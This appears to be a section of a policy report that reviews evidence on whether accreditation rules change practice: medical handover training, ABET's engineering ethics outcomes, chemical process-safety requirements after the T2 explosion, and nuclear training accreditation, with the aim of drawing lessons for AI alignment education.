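All 107 programmes had ACGME accreditation and met the same published requirements, yet the complication rate for graduates of the worst group was about a third higher than for graduates of the best. Accreditation had not made the other programmes do whatever the better ones were doing. The accreditor could have learned a lot by following graduates' patients in this way, but such evidence is rare. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* covered 97 studies, and this study was the only one that linked where practising doctors had trained to how their patients did.

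### A handover routine that residents practised

Handovers became more frequent after the ACGME limited residents' hours. According to *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, the ACGME requires paediatric residency programmes to ensure that handovers are effective but leaves the method to each programme.

I-PASS is one such method. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness, and synthesis by the receiver. Suppose a resident is going home and handing over a child with severe asthma. The resident would first say that the child is unstable, then give a short history and list what needs doing that night, such as checking the child's oxygen level at midnight. The resident would also explain what to do if things go wrong, such as calling intensive care if the oxygen level drops below a stated figure. Finally, the doctor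 taking over repeats the main points so that the resident can correct misunderstandings before leaving.

Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced the I-PASS handover routine in nine paediatric residency programmes in the United States and Canada. Residents attended a two-hour workshop, practised handovers in role-play, and then used the routine on their wards, where senior doctors watched them and gave feedback. Each hospital also changed its written handover document to match. Researchers reviewed 10,740 admissions from before and after the change, checking the records and staff reports for medical errors.

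Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from medical care fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. The handovers took no longer than before.

The study had no control group, so hospitals might have been getting safer anyway. Two details make that less likely to explain the whole result. Unpreventable injuries did not change significantly, although a general change in how sick the children were, or how carefully reviewers read the records, should have affected those too. The hospitals also started at different times, so a single outside event could not easily have produced the result. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and the study cannot separate the effect of the training from the effects of the new documents and the feedback.

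Later results are less impressive for harm to patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, checked 705 written handovers by orthopaedic teams. Eight of nine elements had improved 18 months after the training, but readmissions and complications such as urinary infections did not change significantly. Those complications have many causes besides a bad handover, and a study of this size would probably miss a small benefit. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (2026) reported that every element of the handover improved in a Sudanese teaching hospital, despite shortages of supplies and poor information systems. The routine can evidently improve handovers without a rich hospital's resources, but this doesn't show whether it made those patients safer.

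Keeping the habit going also takes effort, which *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls the most evident limitation of I-PASS. The paper describes a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised residents' compliance from 73% to 96%. The form reminded residents when they needed it, which an initial workshop cannot do.

I-PASS had several advantages over an ethics course. It told residents exactly what to do, and a supervisor could see in a few minutes whether they were doing it. Residents used it several times a day, starting almost immediately, and the people around them used it too. An accreditor could write a requirement with these features by asking programmes to show that trainees perform a named check correctly on real work. The I-PASS results don't show that such a requirement would succeed by itself. Starmer and colleagues worked with hospitals that had agreed to take part,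 and a programme that only wants to pass its review may put in much less effort.

Residents learn where they work, so the ACGME can make rules about both their training and their conduct on the job. ABET, which accredits university degrees, can ask a computing department to teach students how to test a model for misaligned behaviour, but it has no authority over the company where a graduate later trains models. If the senior engineers there skip those tests, the graduate will probably learn to skip them too.

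## The 2000 reform of engineering accreditation and its ethics requirement

In 1996 ABET replaced detailed rules about the content of engineering degrees with Engineering Criteria 2000 (EC2000), a list of eleven things that graduates should know or be able to do. Two of them concerned ethics and the effects of engineering on society. The reform is a closer precedent for alignment training than most of the medical cases, because ABET also accredits computing degrees and many of the students it affected would never need a licence. Engineering departments taught more about ethics and society afterwards, probably partly because of the new criteria. There is much less evidence that engineers behaved differently.

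### From required courses to student outcomes

For most of the second half of the twentieth century, ABET's criteria dictated an engineering degree's curriculum, staffing and facilities. By the 1980s employers were complaining that new engineers knew plenty of mathematics but communicated badly, worked poorly in teams and overlooked the social side of technical problems. Lattuca, Terenzini and colleagues (2006) report in *The Changing Face of Engineering Education* that many deans blamed ABET's course and credit-hour rules, which left them little room to make changes. In 1992 a representative of the deans took the complaint to ABET, and some deans suggested they needed a different accreditor.

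ABET spent four years preparing new criteria. In 1994 it held three workshops for more than 125 people from universities, companies and government. Its board approved the criteria in 1996, after public comment, and ABET piloted them in 1996–97. Programmes due for review between 1998 and 2000 could choose the old criteria or the new ones, and from 2001 every programme under review had to meet the new ones. Since reviews come every six years, a programme that chose the old criteria in 2000 might not have to meet the new ones until 2006.

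*Engineering Change* (2006), the executive summary of a study that ABET commissioned, gives the original wording of the eleven outcomes. One was "an understanding of professional and ethical responsibility". Another was a broad enough education to understand how engineering affects the world and society. The rest covered technical abilities, such as designing experiments, and general ones, such as teamwork.

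EC2000 kept some rules about course content. Students still needed a year of mathematics and basic science and a year and a half of engineering topics, but there were no required hours for ethics. Every student also had to complete a major design project that took account of "most of" eight considerations. These included ethics, as well as health and safety, so a project could leave out either.

ABET later cut the eleven outcomes to seven, in a revision effective from 2019–20. Under ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs, 2025*, outcome 2 is an ability to produce designs that meet a need "with consideration of public health, safety, and welfare", as well as wider social, environmental and economic factors. Outcome 4 is an ability to "recognize ethical and professional responsibilities in engineering situations" and to make informed judgements that consider the effects of engineering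 on people, economies and the environment. In July 2026 NC State's *Student Outcomes* still listed the revised outcomes for its engineering students.

The revision requires more than the original did, because a student can understand a responsibility without being able to judge a hard case. Accreditors in other countries mostly require less. *What is the role of ethics in accreditation documentation from a global view?* (Junaid, Gwynne-Evans and colleagues, 2022) compared engineering accreditation documents covering twelve countries. In all of them, the outcomes on ethics mostly used verbs at the level of "understand", and less often verbs that call for analysis or action.

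When EC2000 arrived, many engineering schools had little existing ethics teaching to count toward its requirement. Undark's *Before the Bridge Falls Down* cites a survey compiled in 2000 in which about two-thirds of engineering schools required no coursework in ethics. Most medical schools were already teaching some ethics when the LCME began to require it, so the engineering requirement could change more of what students learned than the medical one could.

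### What teachers, graduates and employers reported

In 2002, ABET commissioned researchers at Pennsylvania State University to study the effects of the new criteria. *Measuring the Impact of Professional Accreditation on Student Experiences and Learning Outcomes* (Volkwein, Lattuca and colleagues, 2007) covered 203 programmes at 40 institutions, in seven branches of engineering. During 2003–04 the researchers surveyed about 4,300 students who were finishing their degrees, about 5,400 people who had graduated in 1994, 1,243 teachers and 147 programme chairs. Well under half of the graduates they contacted replied.

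At least three-quarters of the chairs said their programmes now put more emphasis on communication, teamwork and design. Between half and two-thirds of teachers had increased their use of methods such as group work and case studies in a course they taught regularly. Emphasis on professional and societal issues, including ethics, rose less. On a five-point scale where 3 meant no change, the chairs rated this change at about 3.9 on average, and the teachers, who were describing one of their own courses, rated it at about 3.5.

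The graduates rated their own abilities at graduation from 1 (no ability) to 5 (high ability). The researchers combined the answers into nine scales and adjusted them for the type of institution and for students' backgrounds, such as school grades and family income. All nine averages were higher for 2004 than for 1994. The table gives the four largest differences and the smallest.

| Self-rated ability | 1994 graduates | 2004 graduates | Effect size (standard deviations) |
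|---|---|---|---|
| Societal and global issues | 2.95 | 3.65 | +0.80 |
| Applying engineering skills | 3.56 | 3.95 | +0.47 |
| Working in groups | 3.83 | 4.22 | +0.47 |
| Ethics and professionalism | 3.66 | 4.04 | +0.46 |
| Applying mathematics and science | 4.02 | 4.07 | +0.07 |

An effect size here is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. On societal and global issues, the average rose by 0.70 points and the standard deviation was a little under 0.9, so the effect size was 0.80. The average 2004 graduate therefore gave a higher rating than about 79% of 1994 graduates, compared with 50% if there had been no change. The figure is about 68% for ethics and professionalism and about 53% for mathematics and science.

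Some teachers had feared that ethics and teamwork would take time away from mathematics and science. There was no sign of this in the graduates' answers or in the researchers' survey of 1,622 employers. More than 90% of employers thought that new engineers were at least adequately prepared in mathematics, science and technical skills. Employers saw no change in these areas over the previous decade, and modest improvements in communication and teamwork.

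But employers on the whole reported a slight decline in the area where graduates reported the most progress. Barely half of employers thought new engineers adequately understood the organisational, cultural and environmental context of their work. The two surveys used different questions, so graduates could have learned more about world affairs and still known little about the constraints on a real project. Employers may also have paid less attention to this area, since only about a quarter rated knowledge of engineering's global and social context as highly important or essential in a new recruit. Even so, they should have noticed a gain as large as the one graduates reported.

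### Whether the new criteria caused the change

The staggered timetable let the researchers test the effect of the new criteria. In their sample, 48 programmes had chosen a review under the old criteria and so put off EC2000 for six years. If EC2000 reviews caused the change in teaching, these programmes should have been behind the others in 2004.

Volkwein and colleagues compared engineering programmes by when they had their first EC2000 review. Of 15 measures of how programmes had changed, only one differed significantly, and it favoured programmes that had deferred the review. Of 51 comparisons of students' experiences and abilities, 45 showed no significant difference. Three of the other six favoured the deferred programmes, including one in ethics and professionalism, where their graduates rated themselves slightly higher than graduates of programmes reviewed on schedule, from 2001.

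The researchers' explanation is that every department began to prepare once ABET approved the criteria in 1996. According to the 1994 graduates, the deferred programmes had the lowest average on 14 of 17 measures, but they then improved the most on 13. Volkwein and colleagues suspect that these departments knew they were behind and used the delay to catch up. The dates fit this explanation, since the deferred programmes were due for their first EC2000 reviews between 2004 and 2006 and many were probably collecting evidence for them when the survey arrived.

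A general trend in engineering education would also explain the results. If departments were taking up teamwork and ethics for other reasons, the date of a programme's review would make no difference. Departments did have other reasons. Employers had been complaining for twenty years, and the National Science Foundation spent the 1990s funding ten coalitions of universities to reform engineering teaching.

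To separate the effect of the criteria from this trend, the researchers would have needed similar programmes that EC2000 never covered. There were hardly any, because ABET accredited 96% of American engineering programmes. They could instead have asked physics or chemistry graduates the same questions. If those graduates' understanding of societal issues had risen just as much, EC2000 could not have been the main cause.

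The biggest improvements came in subjects that EC2000 had newly emphasised. This seems to support the criteria, but the 1994 graduates were recalling what they could do ten years earlier. Engineers with a decade of experience have had time to find out how little they understood about society when they graduated, and have less reason to revise their opinion of their calculus. That alone could produce a large apparent gain in societal issues and a tiny one in mathematics, even if students had learned the same things in both years.

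The researchers defend self-ratings by citing earlier studies in which such ratings correlated fairly well with grades and academic test scores. But none of the tests they list measures ethical judgement. One of the survey's ethics questions asked graduates to rate their ability to understand the engineering code of ethics, but people can understand a code and still ignore it. The researchers had planned to compare scores from 1996 and 2004 on an engineering licensing examination, but could not get permission to use them.

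ABET helped pay for the study and had an interest in a good result. The researchers published the employers' unflattering answers and wrote that the changes were "not attributable solely to EC2000". But their conclusion that the criteria were "working as expected" is more confident than the evidence allows.

Chairs and teachers disagreed about how much ABET had influenced changes to the curriculum. According to *Engineering Change*, 70% of chairs but only 28% of teachers called its influence moderate or strong, while 82% of teachers credited themselves. Both groups may have answered honestly, since a chair who has read the criteria can ask for more teamwork and leave a teacher to work out how to provide it.

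The evidence of ABET's influence is more direct for ethics. Brock Barry and Matthew Ohland studied civil, electrical and mechanical engineering programmes at public universities between 1995 and 2005. Most had added ethics courses or material, and their representatives overwhelmingly gave EC2000 as the reason. Ethics teaching therefore probably grew in large part because programmes anticipated the rule. The general trend may explain more of the growth in teamwork and design, which employers wanted anyway.

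### Compliance without commitment

A department can add ethics to its curriculum to satisfy an accreditor without caring whether students learn it. *Compliance or Catalyst* (Polmear and Bielefeldt, 2022) draws on interviews from 2016 and 2017 with people who taught ethics to engineering students. The interviewers did not ask about accreditation, but it came up in 20 of 38 interviews, with teachers from 17 American institutions.

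Five of the 20 said accreditation was one reason the curriculum included ethics at all. One designed a whole course on ethics and society after EC2000 led his department to look for a way to meet the new outcome. Another, who taught environmental engineering, said ABET was the main reason her final-year design course covered ethics, and that its requirement protected her from objections. A chemical engineer pointed to her field's own ABET criteria, which require teaching about process hazards.

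Seven described the requirement as a formality. A nuclear engineer said that his programme was "nominally ticking that box", and an electrical engineer said that at his university "minimal compliance is the rule". A computer engineer whom Polmear and Bielefeldt call Deb sat on her department's curriculum committee when EC2000 came in. She remembered the committee asking "how can we get past this requirement" without doing anything.

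All seven were describing their colleagues or their universities rather than their own teaching. The project had also selected them as possible examples of good practice, so they may have judged their colleagues more harshly than an average teacher would. But their accounts are supported by the research of Barry and Ohland, who read the self-studies that departments had written for ABET and found that some programmes appeared to be meeting the ethics outcome with very little material.

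Deb's department eventually put ethics into a course that she taught. She felt unprepared and believed the whole department would blame her if ABET complained. A teacher of final-year design at another university described similar pressure and said ethics was the part of the course he felt least confident about. Once one person is responsible for an outcome, everyone else in the department can forget about it. An alignment requirement could easily be left to one person in the same way in a computing department where only one member of staff, or none, has worked on the subject.

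Outcome criteria make this easier, because the department chooses both the teaching and the evidence that it worked. A fixed number of hours would at least have forced departments to spend time on ethics, though Flexner's complaint about attendance registers would apply to that too. A requirement can also create resentment. Two of the teachers said that colleagues saw ABET's demands as an attack on their academic freedom, and one of them, a department head, found it hard to get people to teach ethics "just because ABET requires it".

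Some students pick up the same attitude. Goldenkoff and Cech, in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, report that about a third of the engineering students they interviewed were apathetic about ethics training and described it as "just a box to check off". One said they would be furious if they had to pay for an ethics class. Goldenkoff and Cech also cite a 2018 study in which more than a quarter of the engineering professors interviewed thought that ethics and social effects lay outside "real" engineering.

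### Concern for the public and conduct at work

The sociologist Erin Cech followed students at four American colleges through their engineering degrees after the ethics outcome became compulsory. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), she tracked how important they thought it was to meet their ethical responsibilities, understand the consequences of technology, understand how people use machines, and be socially conscious. Their concern for public welfare fell significantly during the degree. It did not recover among those who went on to engineering jobs, according to UNC Charlotte's summary of the paper.

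Cech's findings are consistent with the Penn State results. The graduates of 2004 said they understood ethics fairly well, and Cech's students could have said the same while caring about it less. The findings also do not show that the ethics outcome failed, because concern might have fallen further without it. But an accreditor that required students to understand their duty to the public, and checked only for that, would not have noticed the decline.

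Cech found that students' concern for the public was related to what their programmes emphasised, and that students saw ethics and social issues as less central to their degrees than mathematics and science. In a 2014 interview with NSPE, the American society for licensed engineers, she blamed the culture of engineering rather than cold-hearted engineers. Part of that culture, in her view, is the belief that engineers can and should keep technical work separate from social and political questions. A student who hears about public safety in one lecture and then spends four years on problem sets that never mention it could reasonably conclude that safety is someone else's job. This resembles the hidden curriculum in medicine.

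Later research is more encouraging about the effects of teaching, at least for engineers who remember receiving it. In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (2022), Cech, Finelli and colleagues recruited 120 working engineers through an online platform for paid tasks and asked each to imagine a supervisor falsifying data about a new phone camera, for example to hide the toxicity of its materials. Engineers who recalled undergraduate training in their responsibilities to the public were less likely to call the problem irrelevant to their work or to feel uncomfortable about reporting it. Reporting an imaginary supervisor is much easier than reporting a real one, so these answers are weak evidence of what the engineers would have done at work.

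In *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024), Cech and Finelli then asked a representative sample of more than 500 practising American engineers about real events. Goldenkoff and Cech report that engineers who had received this training in their engineering classes were 30% more likely than untrained ones to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52% more likely to have acted on one. Training at work or through professional societies seemed to have comparatively little effect. This is some of the best evidence that required ethics teaching could change what engineers do, and it conflicts with the medical evidence that habits come mainly from the workplace.

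The survey has two large weaknesses. It relied on engineers' own reports of their training and conduct, and someone who takes ethics seriously is more likely to choose an ethics course, remember it years later, and speak up at work. Some of the difference would therefore exist even if the courses had no effect. The survey also could not show whether speaking up prevented any harm.

A stronger test would follow students from before a course until several years into their jobs and compare them with a group who did not take it. The master's course that Cech and Finelli describe in *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (2025) could be tested this way. It is meant to make engineers better at recognising and responding to their responsibilities to the public.

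Even if such courses work, an accreditation requirement may not lead many people to take one. Nearly a third of the engineers in the 2024 study said they had never been trained in their responsibilities to the public by a university, an employer or anyone else. Some of them must have graduated before 2001. Others probably attended accredited programmes that met ABET's ethics requirement with material they did not remember.

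## The process safety requirement after the T2 Laboratories explosion

In 2011 ABET added process safety to its requirements for chemical engineering degrees. Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle chemicals. The requirement is probably the closest precedent for mandatory alignment training, because students must learn how a system they are designing could go dangerously wrong. More departments now require a process safety course than in 2006, and nearly all cover the subject in final-year design projects. But there seems to be no evidence on whether graduates have become better at spotting hazards, or whether fewer accidents have followed.

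### A reaction that nobody had tested at high temperature

T2 Laboratories was a company of 12 people in Jacksonville, Florida, founded by a chemist and a chemical engineer. It made a petrol additive in a 2,450-gallon steel reactor. In the first step, molten sodium reacts with an organic compound and gives off heat. If the cooling system removes the heat too slowly, the temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and raises the temperature further. Engineers call this a runaway reaction.

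On 19 December 2007 the operator making the company's 175th batch reported a cooling problem. About ten minutes later the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four employees, including the chemical engineer who co-owned the company, and injured 32 people, 28 of them at neighbouring businesses.

The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, investigated the explosion for nearly two years. Its *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) concludes that T2 did not recognise that the reaction could run away. The chemist had made about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor and said the temperature never went above 380°F (193°C). The board had a laboratory test the recipe, which showed that a second, much more violent reaction between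 the sodium and the solvent began above 390°F (199°C).

The reactor had a rupture disk, which bursts to release excess pressure, but the engineer had sized it for normal operation. It was set to burst at 400 pounds per square inch. A disk set at 75 would probably have released the pressure before the second reaction could start.

T2 had also missed several warnings. Three of its first ten full-size batches heated up unexpectedly, and the company kept changing the recipe without investigating the cause. A design consultant had recommended a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a design and asks what would happen if each part failed. CSB found no evidence that T2 did one. A course on reactive hazards might not have helped owners who disregarded such advice.

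Still, the engineer's last actions suggest he did not understand the danger. He motioned employees away because he expected a fire, then went back into the control room, 50 feet from the reactor, where the explosion killed him. He had a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering and was active on the board that advised his university on its chemical engineering curriculum.

### How good was the evidence that degrees were at fault?

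The board found that most American chemical engineering degrees did not specifically teach students to recognise or manage reactive hazards. It cited a 2006 survey of 180 departments in which only 11% required process safety education. But the survey did not cover reactive hazards, so the board based its finding about them on a sample of curricula.

A later survey by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives a more favourable picture. In 2010, 74% of responding departments said that their courses on reaction kinetics covered safety and runaway reactions, according to *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025). Some may have added the topic after the board's report, but so large a share only a year later suggests that many had already taught it. These courses may still not have taught students how to test for a runaway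 reaction.

The board had already recommended in 2002 that two federal agencies extend their safety rules to more reactive hazards, but by 2009 neither had fully done so. T2's process fell outside both sets of rules. After the explosion, the board addressed its recommendations only to AIChE and ABET, which could change degree requirements without waiting for a regulator.

### From a recommendation to a requirement

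In September 2009 the board asked AIChE and ABET to add awareness of reactive hazards to the requirements for chemical engineering degrees. AIChE is ABET's lead society for the discipline, so its education and accreditation committee drafted the new program criteria. ABET approved them in October 2011 and first applied them in its 2012–13 reviews. Because reviews take place every six years, some departments would not have been reviewed under the new criteria until 2017–18.

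Some departments acted sooner. *Process Safety in the Classroom*, a 2014 conference paper, reports that departments immediately began developing curriculum changes. Departments responded similarly when ABET introduced Engineering Criteria 2000. In both cases, the date of a department's review is a poor guide to when its teaching changed.

The requirement is a short clause in ABET's *2026-2027 Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs*. Students must learn to use science to design, analyse and control processes, and the curriculum must cover "the hazards associated with these processes". This wording covers all process hazards, not only reactive ones, so AIChE went further than the board had asked. CSB (2012) praised AIChE for this and described the change as requiring "proficiency", but the clause only specifies what programs must teach and sets no level of skill for students to reach.

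The people who check compliance therefore have a lot of discretion. AIChE's *Guidelines for PEVs and Programs* (2024), written for ABET's program evaluators and the departments they visit, says the clause does not require a separate course. A department must identify the courses that cover process hazards, go beyond ordinary laboratory safety training, and make hazards part of students' work on process design. It can choose which hazards to cover, and an evaluator may use course titles and catalogue descriptions to judge whether the curriculum meets the requirement.

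The warning addresses a real confusion between laboratory safety and process safety. Learning to wear goggles when handling acid doesn't teach a student to check whether a reactor's cooling system has a backup. AIChE asks evaluators to report after each visit how the curriculum covered process hazards and, if the department cited laboratory training, to explain the connection. *How the ChE Education Community Is Satisfying the Institute's Program Criteria*, a 2022 conference presentation, analysed this feedback without identifying the departments. Other accreditors could use the same method to let a professional society see how departments interpret its rule while keeping individual reviews confidential.

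### Teaching materials that already existed

Departments could respond quickly in part because the chemical industry and AIChE had spent more than twenty years preparing material. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, AIChE set up the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985. Around 1990 the centre published a book of safety problems for use throughout a degree, with free copies for students and solutions for teachers. Daniel Crowl and Joseph Louvar wrote the first process safety textbook suited to undergraduates, as the many earlier books were industrial references.

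In 1992 the centre founded a programme called Safety and Chemical Engineering Education (SAChE). It started with 37 member institutions, grew to over 100, and developed 70 teaching modules. Teachers could attend workshops with plant tours, talks by industry experts and sessions on how to teach the subject. By 2009 students could earn online safety certificates, two of which covered runaway reactions and chemical reactivity.

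SAChE also published eight recommendations for what a graduate should know, in February 2010, between the board's report and ABET's approval of the clause. *What should every graduating chemical engineer know about process safety* (Harding, Harding and Montagna, 2015) lists them. They are much more specific than ABET's clause, and include being able to characterise the hazards of chemicals and being proficient in at least one procedure for identifying hazards. A conference paper, *Integrating Process Safety across the Curriculum*, describes using the eight recommendations to put process safety into eight core courses.

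Process safety had still not become a standard requirement. In 2006, fourteen years after SAChE began, only about a fifth of the departments that answered a survey required a course in it. SAChE's materials made the subject easier to teach, but a department could still decide it had no room for it.

The clause would probably have achieved much less without the teaching materials. Many teachers of chemical engineering have never worked in a chemical plant, and a one-line requirement gives them little help. In 2023, 89% of departments with required courses used the board's accident videos, 83% used textbooks and 63% used SAChE courses. Of the 38 that used a textbook, 89% used Crowl and Louvar's. No one has compared this requirement with a similar one that had no materials, but without them departments would have had to design the course themselves as well as find time for it.

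Good materials did not solve the shortage of willing and qualified teachers. A department can download a module on runaway reactions, but it still needs a teacher who can explain how a real plant would handle one. One respondent told Ford and colleagues that "most faculty are not eager to teach such a course", and others said their departments depended on guest speakers from industry. According to Crowl, a co-author of the paper, teachers' comments about staffing have not changed since 1990.

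### More required courses

Researchers have surveyed chemical engineering departments four times about process safety courses. The table gives the share that required students to take one. The approximate numbers of departments come from multiplying each percentage by the number of replies.

| Year | Departments replying | Required a course | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% | 21 |
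| 2012 | 106 | 27% | 29 |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% | 30 |
| 2023 | 95 | 44% | 42 |

The share of departments with a required course more than doubled, but the clause may explain only part of the increase. The rise between 2006 and 2012 came before evaluators had applied the rule to anyone, although some departments may already have been preparing for it. Between 2012 and 2014, the number of departments reporting a required course stayed roughly the same, and the percentage rose mainly because 25 fewer departments replied. The later increase to 42 departments is stronger evidence that the clause had an effect.

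The surveys did not follow the same departments, and those that care about process safety are probably more likely to answer. CSB's figure for 2006 is 11%, about half the 21% in the table, apparently because it uses the same survey but counts every department that did not reply as having no required course. The 2023 survey also included Canada, which has its own accreditor, and its organisers sent personal emails to people they knew. Over half of its respondents taught process safety themselves.

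Some departments may also have made an existing elective compulsory. The share of departments offering an elective stayed at about 24% from 2006 to 2012, then fell to 9% in 2014. Making an elective compulsory is still useful, because the students who most need a safety course may be the least likely to choose one.

The number of courses is only a partial measure of compliance, since the clause does not require a separate course. In 2023, 22% of departments relied on a required course alone, 22% combined one with teaching in other courses, and 46% taught the subject only within other courses. The remaining tenth or so fit none of these groups.

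Coverage is most complete in the capstone course, the final-year project in which students design a whole process. In a 2022 survey, 97% of respondents said their capstone course covered process safety. AIChE also specifically tells evaluators to look for it there. A 2012 survey asked about 13 safety topics, and the most common, flammability, appeared in 64% of schools' capstone courses. Because the two surveys asked different questions, it is hard to say how much coverage grew between them.

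Teaching about reactivity hazards, the topic that prompted the recommendation, also seems to have spread. In 2010, 25% of departments covered these hazards in their kinetics courses, and in 2020, 68% of kinetics courses did. Changes in the survey questions and in who replied could explain some of the increase. By contrast, 64% of introductory courses on material and energy balances covered safety, health and the environment in 2011, but a 2021 survey found the topic in fewer than half.

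### How deeply departments expect students to learn it

Ford and colleagues also asked how well students should learn ten process safety skills and nine risk management topics, using three levels. Students at the lowest level can remember or understand the material, those at the middle level can apply or analyse it, and those at the highest can use it to evaluate or create something. For example, a student at the lowest level might explain what a runaway reaction is, while a student at the highest might design a reactor and justify how it is protected against runaway reactions.

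Departments that combined a required course with teaching in other courses expected the most, which is unsurprising because they had more time. Those with only a required course came next, and those that only spread the subject across other courses expected the least. This last result surprised Ford and colleagues, since a department could set equally high expectations with either approach.

One explanation is that a separate course gives somebody the time and responsibility to teach the subject properly. When every lecturer is supposed to include a little safety, each can assume that a colleague will cover the hard parts. One teacher complained that safety sometimes seems "just 'added' rather than fully integrated into courses". Another said students could easily reach the lower levels within existing courses, but the higher levels would need much more lecture time.

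One weakness of the comparison is that different kinds of people answered for each group. Of the 42 respondents from departments with a required course, 36 taught process safety, but only 12 of the 44 from departments without one did. Someone who teaches process safety may know about teaching that a colleague would miss, or may be too optimistic about their own course. The answers also describe what teachers expect, and nobody tested the students.

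Finding room for a required course is difficult. Of the respondents whose departments did not have one, 24 mentioned the problem of fitting process safety into the degree, and one said the university was already asking for cuts of about 15 credits. Scheduling the course is also difficult, because students need to know some chemical engineering before they can analyse a plant's hazards, but they need the course before they start their capstone design. Departments most often put it in the fourth year, when some students have already begun that project.

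In Britain, accreditation does not seem to determine how much practical experience students get. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) accredits degrees itself, and its safety centre has published the process safety outcomes that industry expects of undergraduates, but IChemE states that these are not accreditation guidelines. Conlin and Nicholls (2024), in *Assuring competence in process safety for chemical engineers*, recommended embedding the outcomes in teaching. They also wanted students to get practical experience at industrial training facilities, for instance through a summer school, and more IChemE members to help teach undergraduates.

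### The missing evidence on graduates and accidents

A 2021 survey of readers of AIChE's magazine may not show that the requirement failed. Ford and colleagues report that 77% felt they had not received adequate process safety education as undergraduates. Forty per cent had received none, and another 37% had received less than a semester. These two groups also add up to 77%, so the first figure may just count everyone who had less than a semester.

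The survey provides little evidence about the clause. Some readers had graduated recently and others decades earlier, and the published results do not separate them. Those who graduated before the rule took effect in 2012 could not have benefited from it. Separate results for people who graduated before and after the rule would have been far more useful, although older engineers might also remember less of what they were taught.

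No published study appears to measure the clause's effect on graduates' skill, their conduct at work or the number of accidents. An effect on accidents would be very hard to detect. The board's 2002 study found 167 serious reactive incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, or about eight a year. If that rate had continued and better education had prevented one incident in ten, the expected number over ten years would have fallen from 80 to 72, but chance alone would typically move the total by about nine in either direction. New regulations or better equipment could easily produce a change that large.

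Skill would be much easier to measure. Researchers could give new graduates a plant design with a hidden runaway hazard, such as a cooling system with no backup, and see how many notice it and ask for the right tests. They could then compare graduates of departments that teach process safety in different ways. Better departments might attract better students, so the researchers would need to control for skill at other engineering problems. The results would show whether graduates know what to look for, but not whether they would speak up when a manager wants to start production.

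The clause also does not cover some of the people who make dangerous design decisions. A new accreditation rule does not affect people who have already graduated, and T2's engineer already had his degree when he co-founded the company in 1996. The person who developed the reaction was a chemist, and ABET's clause applies only to degrees with titles such as "chemical engineering". ABET's proposed criteria for AI degrees also depend on a degree's title, so they would leave a similar gap.

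## Accredited training inside nuclear power companies

An accreditor reviews the training that American nuclear power companies give their own staff, so it can reach people who already have their degrees. Plants have become much more reliable since it started work in the 1980s, but their equipment, owners and regulation also changed over those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from training.

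In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Official inquiries blamed operators' mistakes on poor training across the industry, according to *Nuclear Worker Training* (Lochbaum, 2016), a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry. The presidential commission on the accident wanted stricter regulation, but it also told the nuclear power companies to police themselves. That December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

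INPO's accrediting board first met in August 1983 and approved five training programmes at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, according to *Training and Qualification*, a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1985 INPO set up a National Academy for Nuclear Training to run accreditation.

### From a list of tasks to an approved programme

Nuclear trainers start with what a particular employee will have to do, whereas a university department usually starts with a subject and asks what students should know about it. The NRC calls the nuclear approach a systems approach to training and describes it in detail in *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, draft guidance for its reviewers published in July 2026.

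Suppose an operator has to start a backup pump when the main pump fails. Trainers and experienced staff list this among the job's tasks and decide whether it needs formal training. They then work out what the operator must know and do, such as which gauge shows the failure and how quickly to act. From this analysis they write a learning objective, a lesson and a test. Once trained operators are back at work, the trainers check whether the lesson helped and change it if it didn't. They also return to the analysis if the plant installs a different pump or another plant reports a pump accident.

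A reviewer can pick one task and follow it from the task list to the test. Under the NRC's draft, reviewers judge separately whether the right documents exist and whether they are any good. In one of its examples, a company passes the first check because it has carefully documented its job analysis, but fails the second because it has wrongly marked a necessary task as needing no training.

Lochbaum describes a plant whose owner had stopped training workers for certain refuelling tasks. Years later, untrained workers put the reactor vessel head back on incorrectly and misunderstood both methods for checking it.

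Simulators let operators practise for emergencies they may never see. Before Three Mile Island, many companies had no simulator and sent operators for limited sessions at one run by a reactor manufacturer. By 2016, every plant had ready access to a full-scale copy of a control room, and operators spent every sixth week retraining there or in a classroom. The NRC's licensing exams for operators also changed. An older exam might have asked a candidate to define the pressure available at a pump's inlet, while a more recent one showed a pump beside a reservoir and asked which change to the installation would increase that pressure.

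An INPO team evaluates a programme, the company responds to the findings, and the board decides whether to accredit the programme or wait. The NRC noted that in the early years INPO took a programme to the board only when it was confident of approval. A high pass rate from that period is therefore a poor measure of how strict the board was. The board could also approve a programme with unresolved problems if the company reported on them frequently.

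Accreditation has to be renewed, and sources differ on how often. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry, says every two years. The Utilities Service Alliance, a group of plant operators, reports renewals that last four years. Both could be right if a plant's operator and maintenance programmes are reviewed in alternate rounds.

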